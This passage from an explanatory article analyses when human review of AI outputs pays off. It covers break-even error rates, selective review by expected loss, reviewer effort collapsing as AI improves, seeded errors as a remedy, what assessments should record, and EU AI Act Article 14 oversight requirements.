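|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 10,000 | 100% | $150,000 | $50,000 | +$100,000 |
| Riskiest 2,000 | 90% | $135,000 | $10,000 | +$125,000 |
| Riskiest 2,000 | 70% | $105,000 | $10,000 | +$95,000 |
| Riskiest 2,000 | 20% | $30,000 | $10,000 | +$20,000 |
| Riskiest 2,000 | 0% | $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |

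Selective review beats full review if it captures more than about 73% of serious errors. The accounting model described earlier captured about 71% of corrections by sending reviewers a fifth of outputs, but nobody knows whether it captured the same share of serious errors.

The 73% comes from applying the break-even rule to the 8,000 outputs that nobody reviews. Skipping their review is justified only if fewer than one in 30,000 has a serious error, and showing that takes 90,000 audits that find no serious errors. An organisation that audits a random 1% of these outputs would check 80 per batch and need 1,125 batches. Random audits can still reveal a selection rule that fails badly, but they can't quickly prove that a rule is safe.

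Choosing which outputs to review by expected loss instead of the chance of error helps when severity is visible in advance. An output with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 error has an expected loss of 10 cents, while one with a 1-in-20,000 chance of a $250,000 error has an expected loss of $12.50. The second is a better use of the reviewer's time, even though an error is 20 times less likely. A bank can apply this by reviewing every payment above a certain size. The method doesn't help with errors whose severity is also hidden, such as a small configuration change that later exposes a customer database.

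### Why better AI can weaken review

The calculations so far hold the detection rate fixed as the error rate changes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that reviewers have less reason to look carefully as errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton describes the resulting "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a company might rationally choose a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating careful inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

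To see why, suppose careful checking costs a reviewer $1 of effort per output and catches 60% of errors, while careless checking catches none. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for each correct output. Careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by 0.6p, and the bonus therefore has to be at least

1 / (0.6 × p)

If 5% of the AI system's outputs are wrong, the employer spends $33 on review for each error caught. If 1 in 10,000 is wrong, each catch costs $16,667, because almost all the review money goes to checking outputs that are correct.

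*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p when payment rises linearly with accuracy. For any payment based only on accuracy, the cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero, though possibly much more slowly.

They propose paying for seeded errors instead. If 1% of outputs contain a seeded error, a bonus of $167 for each one found is enough in this example. The employer pays an average of $1 per output in bonuses, however rare real errors become, plus the cost of making the seeds. Their experiments use simulated reviewers, so they don't show how real people would respond.

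An employer could also pay $16,667 for each confirmed catch of a real error, which would again cost about $1 per output. The impossibility proof doesn't cover this scheme, because the payment depends on whether the AI system was wrong as well as on whether the final output is right. But a careful reviewer would earn the bonus only about once in 17,000 outputs, which may be too rarely to keep anyone alert, whereas seeded errors give reviewers something to find every day.

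The model may exaggerate how quickly professionals stop checking, because people pay attention for reasons other than money. A pharmacist, for example, also wants to avoid killing a patient. Still, the experiments on rare targets described earlier suggest that attention falls even when people aren't deliberately saving effort. Drawing on Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, the HBS AI Institute warns that workers who think an AI system is very good may follow it "mindlessly".

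The next table shows what could happen when an improved AI system makes half as many serious errors.

| Serious errors | Detection rate | Loss avoided per output | Uncaught errors per 100,000 outputs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% | $15.00 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60% | $7.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 30% | $3.75 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 15% | $1.88 | 4.25 |

If the detection rate falls to 30%, a $5 review is no longer worth its cost, and improving the AI system reduces uncaught errors by only an eighth. If the rate falls to 15%, more errors go uncaught than before the improvement.

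In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people make full effort until the AI system's reliability passes a threshold, and then their effort drops abruptly. If reviewers behave this way, a detection rate measured before an upgrade could be badly wrong afterwards.

Reviewers' skill can decline as well as their effort. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from the AI system's failures and lose skill on cases where they rely on it. If they learn and forget at the same basic rate and the AI system fails 1% of the time, they have to handle 99% of cases themselves to keep their skill. But this result holds only if people learn nothing from checking correct outputs. If a correct output teaches them half as much as a failure, the share falls to about 66%, and if it teaches them just as much, the AI system's reliability makes no difference.

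### What an assessment should record and report

An assessment of a review process needs data from before, during and after review. The organisation should record:

- the AI system's output and version before anyone edits it, along with any information about risk that was available then
- which outputs people reviewed, how the organisation selected them, what the reviewer changed and how long it took
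- the outcome of each case, or the reason nobody could observe it
- the severity of each large error, and what would probably have happened without the reviewer, including whether a later check would have caught it
- harmful overrides, using the same threshold for a large case as for catches
- the results of seeded errors, by type, and how often they appeared
- errors found in random audits of approved and unreviewed outputs, with each output's chance of selection
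- the full cost of review, including delays.

An evaluation of oversight should also record whether reviewers were in a position to help. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, conclude from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that effective oversight of AI agents requires knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control and timely intervention. They advise organisations to give overseers enough time, training and authority. A count of stopped errors doesn't distinguish a reviewer who spots an error but can't stop the output from one who never notices it, although the two problems need different solutions.

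The report should give the value of catches and the cost of harmful overrides separately, then the net value with its uncertainty. It should show how much of the total comes from the largest case, the two largest and the five largest. It should also state the break-even error rate and whether the data show that the actual rate is above or below it. If they don't, the report should state that and give the answer under at least one favourable and one sceptical assumption about the missing numbers. Both the error rate and the detection rate should be measured again after each major change to the AI system.

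### When the law requires oversight anyway

For some systems, an unfavourable estimate doesn't legally justify removing human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety laws already regulate.

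Article 14 requires oversight measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. These measures should enable overseers to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every output. If a provider finds that reviewers catch only 15% of serious errors in routine outputs, it could therefore send them fewer outputs with more time for each, plant errors to keep them alert, or add a second safeguard for the errors they miss.
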